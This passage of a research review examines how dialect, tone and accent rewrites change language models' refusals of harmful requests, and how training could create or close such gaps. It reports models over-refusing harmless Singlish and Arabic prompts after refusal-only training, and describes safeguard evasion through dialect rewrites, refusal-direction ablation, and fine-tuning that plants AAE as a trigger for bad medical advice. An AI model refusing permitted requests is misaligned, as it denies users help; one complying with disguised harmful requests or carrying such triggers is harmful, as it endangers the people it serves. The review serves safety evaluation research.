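| SeaLLM 7B | 9.4 → 59.6 | 9.8 → 66.6 | 2.9 → 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9 → 57.1 | 11.5 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 → 36.3 | 0.9 → 45.3 | 0.0 → 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 → 32.2 | 2.6 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 → 54.3 | 50.9 → 76.7 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
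| SEA-LION | 10.2 → 17.6 | 13.8 → 16.3 | 0.3 → 0.1 |

The gap in the first column is 21 to 50 points for five of the six models and about 7 points for SEA-LION. The five larger gaps exceed all of the Pidgin gaps and are too large for judge error to be a likely explanation. GPT-4o mini, which also served as the judge, classified 98.7% of known English statements correctly and 96.3% of Singlish ones. But the gap depends heavily on the task. Most models rarely gave a hateful reply in either variety. When two examples of hateful tweets came before the request, GPT-4o mini's rate in Singlish fell from 32.2% to 0.4%, perhaps because the examples made the purpose of the request more obvious.

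The English and Singlish tweet requests also differ in ways besides dialect. The Singlish requests are for tweets in Singlish, so a model might interpret the hateful message equally well in both varieties but be worse at avoiding hateful content when it writes in Singlish. Only the statement to be rewritten is in Singlish, while the instruction is in standard English. The two sets are also not fully matched. There are 2,563 English statements and 2,314 Singlish ones, and some of the targets change, such as from "immigrants" to "foreign workers" in one pair.

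One of Hu and colleagues' examples combines several of these changes. Qwen refused to write a tweet from an obscene English statement about disabled people but wrote one from the Singlish version. That version adds "lah", but it also misspells the obscenity and calls the targets "handicaps". Either of the last two changes could have helped the prompt get past Qwen's safeguards.

The Singlish statements come from *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), and speakers checked more of them than they wrote. Of the 601 sentence templates, ChatGPT drafted 371 that translators accepted, translators wrote 153 by hand, and 77 came unchanged from an English test set. The result is good evidence that these models wrote hateful tweets more readily when the task involved Singlish, but it doesn't show how much of the gap was due to Singlish grammar or vocabulary. It also doesn't show how the models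 respond to requests for help with fraud or weapons.

Two other projects use text that Singaporeans wrote for each other. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) placed posts from Singaporean forums into prompt templates. SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, refused 9.3% of the unsafe prompts and gave toxic replies to 50.5%. The study has no SAE version of the same posts, so SEA-LION might have done just as badly in SAE. RabakBench, the test set in *Lost in Localization* (2025), combines Singlish forum comments with prompts that language models wrote, and it tests moderation filters rather than chatbot refusals.

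### AAE, Indian English and Nigerian English

For the other three varieties, no published test appears to have compared refusals of harmful prompts written or translated by speakers with refusals of harmful prompts in SAE, though a small test in Indian or Nigerian English could easily have gone largely unnoticed.

The closest data are on Nigerian English, from 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote for TukaBench. One writer asks how to forge exam results and mentions getting good grades "without sitting for some exams in Sokoto". When given these prompts in English, nine models refused an average of 69.8% and gave harmful help with 22.5%. Akinode and colleagues do not say how many of the prompts contain features of Nigerian English, and the prompts have no SAE versions for comparison. Researchers could create a matched test without writing new harmful requests if Nigerian speakers identified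 the prompts with these features and an editor rewrote those prompts in SAE.

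## Which dialect features change refusals

GPT-4o's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench was 14 percentage points higher when the requests were rewritten in dialect. A dialect rewrite changes several things at once, so that figure doesn't show which changes in the wording mattered. There are six main candidates.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Grammar | "She is late" becomes "She late" |
| Vocabulary | "The day after tomorrow" becomes "next tomorrow" |
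| Spelling | "With" becomes "wit" |
| Discourse particles | "Can" becomes "Can lah" |
| Tone | A flat command becomes a friendly or anxious plea |
| Pronunciation | The same words in a Nigerian accent |

The categories overlap, since "lah" can also make a request sound friendlier and "wit" is a spelling that imitates speech. No published study appears to have measured how each component separately affects refusals in English dialects. The available evidence comes from comprehension tests, other languages and speech.

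### Grammar

Ziems and colleagues tested grammatical features one at a time in their error analysis of VALUE, their AAE benchmark. They had trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on SAE sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They took pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, added one AAE feature to the second sentence, and counted how often the label became wrong.

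| Feature | Example | Pairs tested | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped auxiliary | "We better than before" | 1,477 | 4.2% |
| Completive "done" or remote-time "been" | "I done wrote it", "He been ate" | 457 | 3.1% |
| One verb form for all persons | "She study linguistics" | 1,526 | 2.9% |
| Negative concord | "He don't have no camera" | 625 | 6.9% |
| Negative inversion | "Don't no suffering last forever" | 11 | 9.1% |
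| Vocabulary and spelling | "Wit" for "with" | 4,902 | 5.9% |

Completive "done" marks an action as finished, and remote-time "been" places it in the distant past. The analysis pools the two, giving a combined error rate of 3.1%, or about 14 errors. The 95% interval is roughly 1.5% to 4.6%, so the rate is not clearly different from the one for dropped auxiliaries. Negative inversion has the highest rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single error in 11 pairs.

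In about two thirds of the new errors with negative concord, RoBERTa wrongly labeled the sentences as contradicting each other. It may have treated the extra "no" as a stronger denial, or learned to associate negative words in general with contradiction.

These rates overstate the overall loss of accuracy because they count only labels that went from right to wrong, and almost any rewording also turns some wrong labels into right ones. RoBERTa's overall accuracy fell only from 83.6% in SAE to 83.0% with the grammar rules, and to 82.8% when the vocabulary and spelling changes were added. A study of refusals would exaggerate a feature's effect in the same way if it counted only the requests that went from refused to answered.

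Grammar also matters on its own. Ziems and colleagues compared those two versions on seven tasks. On the three with the largest losses, the grammar rules alone produced between 57% and 79% of the drop.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* applied the same approach to more recent models, including GPT-4o mini, rewriting exam-style questions with one Multi-VALUE rule at a time. Replacing "there" with "it", as in "It's some milk in the fridge", lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions where the rule applied. Dropping "is" before a noun lowered it by 1.0 point, and dropping plural endings lowered it by 0.3.

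The researchers also found that features can compound. On 4,452 questions to which three Singlish rules all applied, the rules lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points each when applied separately, a total of 1.2 points, but by 2.0 points when applied together. If refusals behave similarly, testing features only one at a time would underestimate the effect of a dialect.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty edits. One rule changed "can you drive with a beer in texas" to "can y'all drive with a beer in texas", and GPT-4o mini's answer changed from no to yes. "Y'all" normally addresses a group, while the original "you" means anyone, so the edit did not keep the meaning exactly.

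Neither study measured refusals, and a feature's effect on comprehension does not reliably predict its effect on safety. If a feature makes a request hard to understand, the model may deflect instead of giving harmful help. Another feature may leave the request clear but make it look less like the examples on which the model learned to refuse.

### Vocabulary, spelling and particles

Some refusals seem to depend on particular words. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral sentence templates in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the prompts that mentioned a "Black person". The paper attributes the refusals to specific English wording rather than the underlying meaning.

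If this explanation is right, replacing a request's most alarming words should change refusals more than dropping "is" does. A rewrite by Multi-VALUE, which keeps most of the original vocabulary, would then show a smaller gap than a free rewrite by a language model. But the study can't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because translation into Swahili changes the grammar as well as every word. The prompts were also harmless, and Google's Gemini refused none of them in either language.

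SORRY-Bench's results fit the same explanation. Slang raised compliance by GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B almost as much as dialect did, while misspellings had less effect on both models. However, GPT-4 wrote the slang versions freely and may have changed more than the vocabulary. VALUE's dictionary mixes vocabulary and spelling changes, so it can't separate their effects. Splitting the dictionary into two lists would be an easy way to test each effect separately.

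There is even less evidence on particles. Multi-VALUE has no rule for "lah", and the Singlish instruction that Haq and Saldías tested combined "leh" with several other changes. The closest feature in the exam-question study is the Singlish tag "can or not?", which lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when added to the end of a sentence, about as much as any grammatical rule the researchers tested. But that tag turns a sentence into a question, while "lah" mainly conveys the speaker's attitude. According to linguistic research that Haq and Saldías cite, "lah" softens the force of what someone says. If it changed refusals, it might do so by making a request sound friendlier, and an equally friendly phrase in SAE could have the same effect.

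### Translation into Chinese regional varieties

Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, instead changed the whole surface form of each request and added nothing else. A language model translated 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench into Mandarin, Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese. Xu sent each version once to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, and a judge model scored the replies.

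| Version | Harmful compliance | Pooled total |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0–2% | 5 of 300 |
| Mandarin | 2–6% | 8 of 300 |
| Shanghainese and Cantonese | 0–4% | 4 of 200 |
| Classical Chinese | 2–8% | 5 of 100 |

The English and Mandarin totals are larger because Xu repeated those conditions alongside each of the other three varieties. The repeats show roughly how much the results vary by chance. In the three Mandarin runs, GPT-4o complied with 2%, 6% and 2% of the prompts, a spread of two responses. The highest rate in the table, 8%, is four responses from DeepSeek-Reasoner in classical Chinese, a written form not used in everyday speech. Compliance in the two regional varieties was 2% to the nearest percentage point, the same as in English. The paper also reports much higher success rates, but those came from a component other than dialect.

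Xu's results are good evidence that unfamiliar wording doesn't by itself defeat these two models' safeguards on these prompts. They don't rule out an effect like the one in SORRY-Bench, because the AdvBench prompts are so blunt that the models refuse nearly all of them. GPT-4o's rise from 30% to 44% on SORRY-Bench multiplied its odds of complying (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying) by about 1.8. The same increase in odds would raise a 2% compliance rate to only 3.6%, less than one extra response in 50.

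The results also have limits as evidence about English. Shanghainese and Cantonese differ from Mandarin much more than most English dialects differ from SAE, and developers may have included far more or far less of them in training. Chinese regional varieties also use different characters for many common words, while dropping "is" from an English request leaves the other words unchanged. A model could therefore recognise a harmful request more easily in an English dialect. Rewriting a request in an English dialect could also change its tone and politeness in ways that a plain translation into Cantonese did not.

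### Tone and phrasing

Tone matters because dialect rewrites often change it by accident. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote 512 harmful prompts in eleven tones, including curious, fearful, polite and threatening. They used fixed templates and freer rewrites by GPT-4.1, and tested 16 models. On the prompts from HarmBench, one of their three sources, compliance averaged 10% for the originals, 20% for the templates and 36% for the freer rewrites.

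The 20% and 36% figures probably don't measure the effect of any single tone, because the paper's results for individual tones are much lower. On HarmBench, they range from 2.3% for passive-aggressive prompts to 13.8% for curious ones, with an average of 7.4%. The figures would be consistent if the 20% and 36% count a prompt as successful when at least one of its eleven versions worked.

On that reading, eight of the eleven tones made the models less compliant than the original HarmBench prompts did. Only the curious, fearful and compassionate versions made them more compliant, by about 2 to 3 points. On JailbreakHub prompts, the originals averaged 32% compliance and no single tone exceeded 13%. A person who naturally writes in one of these tones may therefore gain nothing, even though being able to try all eleven gives a large advantage.

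Tone could therefore raise or lower compliance with dialect rewrites. Angry and threatening prompts had low compliance on HarmBench (4.4% and 2.8%), and GPT-4o mini rated AAE tweets as more aggressive than their SAE translations in the study by Kondapally and colleagues. If a model interprets AAE as hostile, it might refuse more often, which could hide an increase in compliance caused by grammar or vocabulary. A Singlish rewrite that adds warmth might instead increase compliance. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

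Even neutral phrasing can affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues studied phrases that specify the form of an answer, such as "create a list of" in "create a list of healthy snacks". They removed these phrases from 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets, leaving only the topic, and gave 36 models both versions. Thirty-two of the models complied more often with the full request.

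Part of this effect may be an artefact. A topic on its own is often not a request, so it may be unclear what the user wants, and the researchers' measure doesn't separate refusal from deflection. But they also found the effect in a controlled test with artificial phrases. It was somewhat larger for longer and more complex phrases, but wasn't significantly related to a model's size or release date.

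The link between length and refusals makes it harder to isolate the effect of dialect. Dropping "is" shortens a request, while slang, particles and pleas for help usually lengthen it. A difference in refusals between the original and dialect versions could come from the extra words rather than the dialect.

### Accent with the words unchanged

Researchers can vary the pronunciation of a spoken request while keeping every word the same. Two studies did this by using synthetic voices to read harmful requests in English to models that accept audio. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) tested five models, and *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve. The table gives average harmful compliance for the unmodified recordings.

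| Accent | Roh and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| US | 2.0% | 22.1% |
| Nigerian | 2.1% | not tested |
| Singaporean | 3.2% | not tested |
| Indian | 6.0% | 24.5% |

The two columns differ so much because the studies used different models, prompts and judges, so only comparisons within a column are useful. A Nigerian accent made almost no difference to compliance. A Singaporean accent raised it by about a point overall, but compliance was higher than with the US accent in four models and lower in the fifth.

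In Roh and colleagues' study, the Indian accent raised compliance in all five models, but this is weak evidence about Indian speakers. The voice was produced by using Tamil speech software to read English text, while the Nigerian and Singaporean voices came from software trained on accented English. Compliance reached 19% with other voices made the same way as the Tamil one, such as Japanese and Arabic, and Roh and colleagues suggest that flaws in the artificial speech contributed.

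Peng and colleagues used a voice designed for Indian English and found a smaller difference in compliance, 2.4 points. More than a third of it came from one model, Spirit LM, whose compliance rose by similar amounts with British and Australian accents. Changing only the speaker also raised compliance, which averaged 23.5% with male US voices and 23.4% with female ones, more than a point above the default US voice. For GPT-4o-Audio, the Indian accent raised compliance from 3.3% to 3.7%, or one additional response out of 246.

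These experiments suggest that an ordinary accent has a small effect when the words are the same. They don't show how a chatbot responds to written dialect, because even a respelling such as "dat" changes the text the model receives.

### An experiment that would separate the features

Researchers would test which features matter by adding them to requests one at a time and in combination, then measuring compliance. A Singlish study might test six features: dropping "is", dropping plural endings, using a local word, respelling a word, adding "lah" and making the tone friendlier. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 versions of every request, including the SAE original.

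The results could then go into a logistic regression:

logit P(comply) = αᵢ + Σ βf·xf

P(comply) is the probability that the model complies. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. The prompt effect αᵢ describes how readily the model complies with request i in SAE. The term xf is 1 if feature f is present and 0 otherwise.

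The coefficient βf is the change in the log-odds of compliance when researchers add feature f to a request and change nothing else. It is positive if the feature makes the model more likely to comply and negative if it makes the model less likely to. Adding the feature multiplies the odds of compliance by e^βf. The same coefficient can mean very different changes in percentage points, depending on how likely the model was to comply without the feature.

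| βf | Odds multiplied by | From 2% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 3.6% | 16.8% | 64.6% |
| 1.1 | 3.00 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 75.0% |

The prompt effect is necessary because some requests are much more likely to be refused than others. Haq and Saldías used a model of this kind for Gemma's refusals, and their prompt effects had a standard deviation of about 10. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of refusal by about 22,000. Any feature effect would be hard to detect among differences that large unless researchers compared versions of the same request.

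The results also show why researchers should report percentage points as well as odds. When no identity was stated, the odds of refusal for a given prompt fell by 99.88%. But across all the prompts, refusals fell from 22.8% to 3.6%, an 87% drop in the overall odds.

The equation above assumes that the effects of features add up on the log-odds scale. Since the three Singlish rules raised compliance more together than separately, researchers should also include terms for pairs of features. A positive coefficient for the pair "lah" and dropped "is", for instance, would mean that the two together raise the log-odds of compliance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

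Testing features in combination also gives more precise estimates than testing them one at a time with the same number of responses. Six features give 64 possible versions of each request. A well-chosen set of 16 is enough to distinguish each feature's average effect from the effects of pairs, and 32 are enough to estimate the pairs' effects too. With 200 requests in 16 versions each, every feature would be present in half of the 3,200 responses. If the model complied about 30% of the time, the 95% interval for each feature's effect would be about ±3 percentage points, even if the analysis ignored that the same requests appear in every version. Splitting the 3,200 responses between the SAE original and six single-feature versions would give an interval of about ±6 points.

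The set of requests should include many borderline cases, because a request that the model always refuses, whatever the wording, can't be used to compare the features' effects. Each request must also contain the grammar that the rules change. SORRY-Bench's requests are all commands, and a command such as "Write a letter" has no "is" to drop. VALUE could apply negative concord to only 4% of its sentence pairs in the task described above. Adding a sentence of background to each request would create more places to apply the rules.

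Some dialect features always change a request's length. If every request with "lah" is one word longer than the same request without it, a regression cannot separate the effect of "lah" from the effect of an extra word. To keep length fixed, researchers would need Standard American English (SAE) controls that add a neutral word in the same place. For features that remove a word, the control would remove a different word that does not affect the meaning.

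Adding a feature must not change what the request means. If it also makes the request vaguer or less harmful, βf measures the model's reaction to a different request. Remote-time "been", for example, places an event in the distant past, so the SAE version must also say that the event happened long ago. Dialect speakers should therefore do blind checks of every version. Tone needs a separate measure, because a rule intended to change grammar may also make a request sound ruder.

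A second regression should use refusal as the outcome, because a feature that only turned refusals into deflections would have a coefficient of zero in the compliance regression. Researchers should also test several local words, respellings and friendly phrases, since a result from one example might not apply to others of the same kind.

Even precise coefficients would not be enough to predict the dialect gap for real users, because speakers vary in which features they use. A speaker may drop "is" in one message and never write "lah". Researchers would have to combine the coefficients with data on how often each feature appears in the messages speakers send. They could then compare the predicted gap with the gap on requests that speakers had rewritten themselves. If the measured gap were much larger, the six features would leave out something important about the dialect.

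## How training could create or remove a dialect gap

A dialect gap could arise because a model saw little of the dialect while learning to predict text and so understands it poorly, which should mainly cause deflection. A gap could also arise because the model's safety training rarely included the dialect, which should increase harmful compliance.

### How much AAE is in pretraining data

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched for AAE in 12 open collections of text that developers use for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A classifier labelled 0.007% of the documents in the RedPajama collection as AAE. The highest share was 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which its creators filtered less. The share in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, was 0.0009%.

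The 0.12% in a collection called Dolma still amounts to 3.1 million documents. But the classifier often mislabelled documents. Three AAE speakers checked 1,054 of the texts it had picked out from the web collection C4. They found AAE features in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier could also miss AAE in documents written mostly in SAE, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

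Filtering removes AAE disproportionately. C4 has versions with and without a block list of offensive words, and the published counts show that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAE. Omitting "is" was among the most common AAE features before the list was applied and much rarer afterwards. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard AAE than SAE.

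The AAE that remains is often a poor sample of how people write. The speakers found AAE features in some C4 texts, but judged 51% of those texts unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated AAE. About 12% of the documents labelled AAE overlapped with hip hop lyrics.

These findings don't show whether models would comply with harmful requests more or less often when the requests are in dialect. Adding more AAE to pretraining could even increase harmful compliance if models understood AAE better but their safety training stayed in SAE. The study also covers only AAE, and the researchers had no access to the pretraining data for GPT-4o or Llama 3.

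### Reward models score AAE less accurately

After pretraining, many developers train a reward model, which scores how good a response to a prompt is. It learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They converted the prompts and responses into AAE using VALUE's grammar rules and a second tool that respells words to imitate pronunciation. All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better response, with drops of 1 to 7 percentage points, averaging 4. The drops were statistically significant in 12 models.

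All 17 models also scored SAE responses higher than the same responses converted to AAE. That preference may partly reflect flaws in the converted text, because results were mixed on 2,365 pairs in which people wrote both versions. Six models scored the SAE texts significantly higher, nine scored the AAE texts higher, and two showed no clear difference. But those texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, so they aren't an ideal test either.

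Lower accuracy doesn't by itself predict more harmful compliance, because the errors included favoring both harmful answers and needless refusals. With the text in AAE, one reward model scored revealing a partner's phone PIN above refusing to reveal it. Another scored a flat refusal above a sympathetic answer to someone asking where to have a sick dog put down.

The PIN example also shows a problem with the test. The conversion respelled much of the refusal ("deh owner of deh device") but left the harmful answer, "1234", unchanged, so a reward model that gave lower scores to any respelled text would be biased towards the leak. If the chatbot being trained replied in SAE, as most do, its refusal would not be respelled and so would not get the lower score.

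A reward model influences a chatbot only through the prompts that developers use in training. Mire and colleagues found very little AAE in the public preference datasets they could examine. If training prompts contain similarly little, the reward model's errors on AAE prompts would seldom affect the chatbot directly. The lack of AAE could matter more, because the chatbot would be trained on few examples of harmful AAE requests being refused.

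### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look for a dialect effect inside the model. They start with the same subtraction that Aziz and colleagues used for their harmfulness direction, applied to a layer's activations (the numbers it produces as it processes a prompt):

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They compute r at many layers and positions in the prompt, then keep the version whose removal reduces refusals most. This is the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation x, they subtract the part of x that lies along it:

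x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and x · r̂ measures the strength of the refusal signal. Adding a multiple of r to x instead makes the model more likely to refuse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction found in one language works in others, using English prompts translated into 13 languages. Removing the English direction greatly reduced refusals in the other languages. Removing a direction found in German, Chinese or Thai also greatly reduced refusals across languages, leaving models refusing around 10% of harmful prompts or fewer.

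Refusal rates differed across languages despite the shared direction. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the harmful prompts in English and 17% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their scores only partly support this. Llama's separation score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet the model refused more than 96% of the harmful German prompts.

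Transfer also weakens in languages where a model already rarely refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* tested Qwen2.5-14B in three more languages.

| Language | Harmful prompts refused | Refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 75% | 99% |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% |

Directions found in Bashkir and Tajik barely worked, even in those languages, but the Belarusian direction worked about as well as the English one in most cases. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and the three models that Wang and colleagues examined in most detail each refused over 90% of harmful prompts in Russian.

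AAE and Singlish share far more with SAE than Belarusian does with English, so the SAE refusal direction probably works in both dialects. No published study appears to have tested this. It would be more useful to measure the strength of the signal, x · r̂, for the same harmful request in SAE and in dialect. Suppose a model refuses when the signal exceeds 5, and dialect lowers the signal by 1. The model would still refuse a blunt request whose signal fell from 9 to 8, but it would answer a borderline one whose signal fell from 5.5 to 4.5. This would fit both Xu's results on blunt AdvBench prompts and GPT-4o's gap on SORRY-Bench.

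Researchers who measure only a single direction may miss other effects of dialect. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but that even five could not reliably control refusals made for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 directions that all produced refusals, and found that some led models to call a request unethical while others led them to call it unclear. Dialect could make a model more likely to call a request unclear without changing its safety refusals, so researchers would need to measure both signals.

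### Making AAE a trigger for bad behaviour

Fine-tuning can be used to create a dialect difference deliberately. In preliminary experiments from December 2025, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored almost the same on SAE and AAE versions of a small set of test questions. The researcher then tested a version of the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, in which the users' questions were in SAE. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

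On most of the test questions, this version behaved better when the question was in AAE. Two questions were exceptions, and a third question got very bad answers in both dialects. The bad behaviour learned in SAE therefore carried over only partly to AAE. If refusals learned in SAE also carried over only partly, harmful requests would succeed more often in AAE than in SAE. The experiment did not test this, because none of its questions was a request that a model should refuse.

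In the last experiment, the researcher fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 medical questions, half in AAE with bad advice and half in SAE with sound advice. Afterwards, the model's answers scored considerably lower in AAE than in SAE on every test question, including those unrelated to medicine. However, the model also gave some very bad answers to three of the SAE questions.

GPT-4o mini wrote the AAE training data, and a language model also wrote the test questions. In one test question, "something" becomes "somethin'" and "urgently" becomes "ASAP", so the trigger could be respelling or slang rather than AAE grammar. The experiment used few test questions and didn't pair the bad advice with SAE or misspelled text for comparison, so it doesn't show that AAE is an especially easy trigger.

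The result still shows that a model can learn to treat people differently because of how they write. Someone who inserted such examples into a developer's training data could make the model give AAE speakers bad medical advice while tests in SAE looked normal. Ordinary training data would rarely pair a dialect with bad answers so consistently.

### Safety training in the standard variety

The nearest test of whether more safety training in the standard variety could close a dialect gap without dialect data is in Arabic. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models on refusals and helpful answers in Modern Standard Arabic, then tested the models in Arabizi, informal Arabic written in Latin letters.

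| Model | Harmful refused, standard Arabic | Harmful refused, Arabizi | Harmless refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86% → 92% | 70% → 75% | 45% → 43% |
| Fanar 9B | 75% → 90% | 44% → 53% | 3% → 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% → 93% | 84% → 89% | 50% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71% → 93% | 23% → 35% | 15% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% → 92% | 30% → 43% | 8% → 11% |

Refusals of harmful prompts rose by an average of 16 points in standard Arabic and 9 in Arabizi. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different prompts. The judge was also less accurate in Arabizi, agreeing with people on 77.5% of responses, compared with at least 87.5% in the other forms of Arabic. The figures count only refusals, so some of the remaining Arabizi responses may be deflections.

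Arabizi changes the alphabet, so it is a harsher test than most English dialects. Egyptian and Levantine Arabic, written in Arabic letters, are better comparisons. The original models generally lost less in these two dialects than in Arabizi, but Zbib and colleagues did not report the fine-tuned versions' results in either dialect. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test for AAE, Indian English or Nigerian English.

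### Adding dialect to the safety data

Training on harmful requests in the dialect itself is the only remedy that has been tested directly in one of the four varieties. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned SEA-LION on prompts made from their dataset of Singlish forum posts. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts. They then tested the model on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 harmless prompts made in the same way.

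The model was first trained on example answers. Some versions then learned from responses labelled good or bad, using either KTO or DPO. KTO can use a single labelled response, while DPO needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Only the unsafe prompts had such pairs, so DPO could not learn from the harmless ones.

| Training in Singlish | Unsafe prompts refused | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
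|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| Example answers | 98.5% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Example answers, then KTO | 99.6% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Example answers, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| Example answers, then DPO on unsafe prompts only | 99.4% | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| DPO on unsafe prompts only | 92.7% | 7.4% | 69.4% |

Example answers alone produced almost all of the improvement. But 98.5% of the replies counted as refusals and 9.8% as toxic, so at least 8% counted as both. The toxicity detector may have reacted to offensive words repeated in refusals, or some replies may have begun with a refusal and then complied. The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but in its table, the version with the highest refusal rate cut toxic replies from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%.

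Harmless Singlish in the training data kept over-refusal low. Without it in the second step, the model refused about a quarter to a third of harmless Singlish prompts, and DPO alone made it refuse most of them. Singlish speakers would then have a safer but much less useful chatbot. Training on refusals alone caused the same problem in the Arabic study, where all five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 30 training steps.

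The study didn't include SAE versions of the prompts, so it can't show whether the training closed a dialect gap. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written English statements about minority groups, toxic replies also fell from 19.5% to 5.9% in the version trained with example answers and then KTO. Singlish training may therefore have made the model safer in both varieties, which could leave the difference between them unchanged. The original SEA-LION also had no dedicated safety training, so it had more room to improve than a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

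Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAE without its speakers' consent and involvement could threaten their privacy and reinforce caricatures. The safety data need dialect in the requests, but developers can leave the refusals in SAE. Both Deas and Mire cite a study in which AAE speakers preferred a chatbot that replied in SAE.

### Matching safety examples to the style of use

Developers may also fine-tune a chatbot on harmless conversations so that it serves dialect speakers better. Oh and colleagues offer their DialectLLM conversations for this purpose. Research on other styles suggests a risk that a model trained on many harmless requests in one style will come to treat the style itself as a sign that a request is harmless.

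Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 10,000 harmless requests in a single style, such as requests for lists or poems, then measuring how often the models complied with harmful requests in that style. Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples rewritten in the same style. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from before fine-tuning, in percentage points.

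| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |

For lists, safety examples in mixed styles worked almost as well as matched ones, but for the other three styles, matched examples did 18 to 27 points better. The matched examples had little effect on how well Llama answered harmless requests. The average loss in performance was also small for the other two models, although Qwen2.5-3B gained only about half as much from its training in Shakespearean English when the safety examples were included.

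Shakespearean English is the nearest of these styles to a dialect, but the requests were written in modern English and only asked for an answer in Shakespearean English. A Singlish speaker writes the harmful part of the request in Singlish too, and nobody appears to have tested whether the remedy works on such requests. If it does, it would need only fifty examples per dialect, which speakers could write or correct by hand to avoid the errors of machine rewriting. But a set that small would contain only a few examples of each dialect feature and might not protect speakers who use features it lacks.

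### Converting messages to standard English

Instead of retraining the chatbot, a developer could have a second model rewrite each message in neutral SAE. Panda and Rai tried this on harmful prompts they had rewritten in emotional tones, using GPT-4.1 to remove the tone. Across 16 models, average compliance on HarmBench prompts fell from 36% to 11%, close to the 10% for the original wording. The 36% and 11% are comparable only if both count success across all eleven tones, as the 36% does.

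On JailbreakHub prompts, compliance fell from 49% to 6%, far below the 32% for the originals. GPT-4.1 must therefore have removed more than the tone it was asked to remove. Many JailbreakHub prompts contain elaborate instructions for getting past safeguards, and the rewriting may have deleted those too. Deleting text this way helps with harmful prompts, but deleting parts of a harmless message would make the answer worse.

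Neither test involved dialect. For a dialect speaker, the rewriter would have to interpret the dialect correctly before passing the message to the chatbot. If rewriting changed the meaning of everyday messages as often as it changed when Zhou and colleagues translated AAE exam questions back into SAE, about one in 16 messages would reach the chatbot with a different meaning, and the user might never learn why the answer was wrong. SAE users would rarely have this problem. Rewriting would also make every message slower and more expensive to process.

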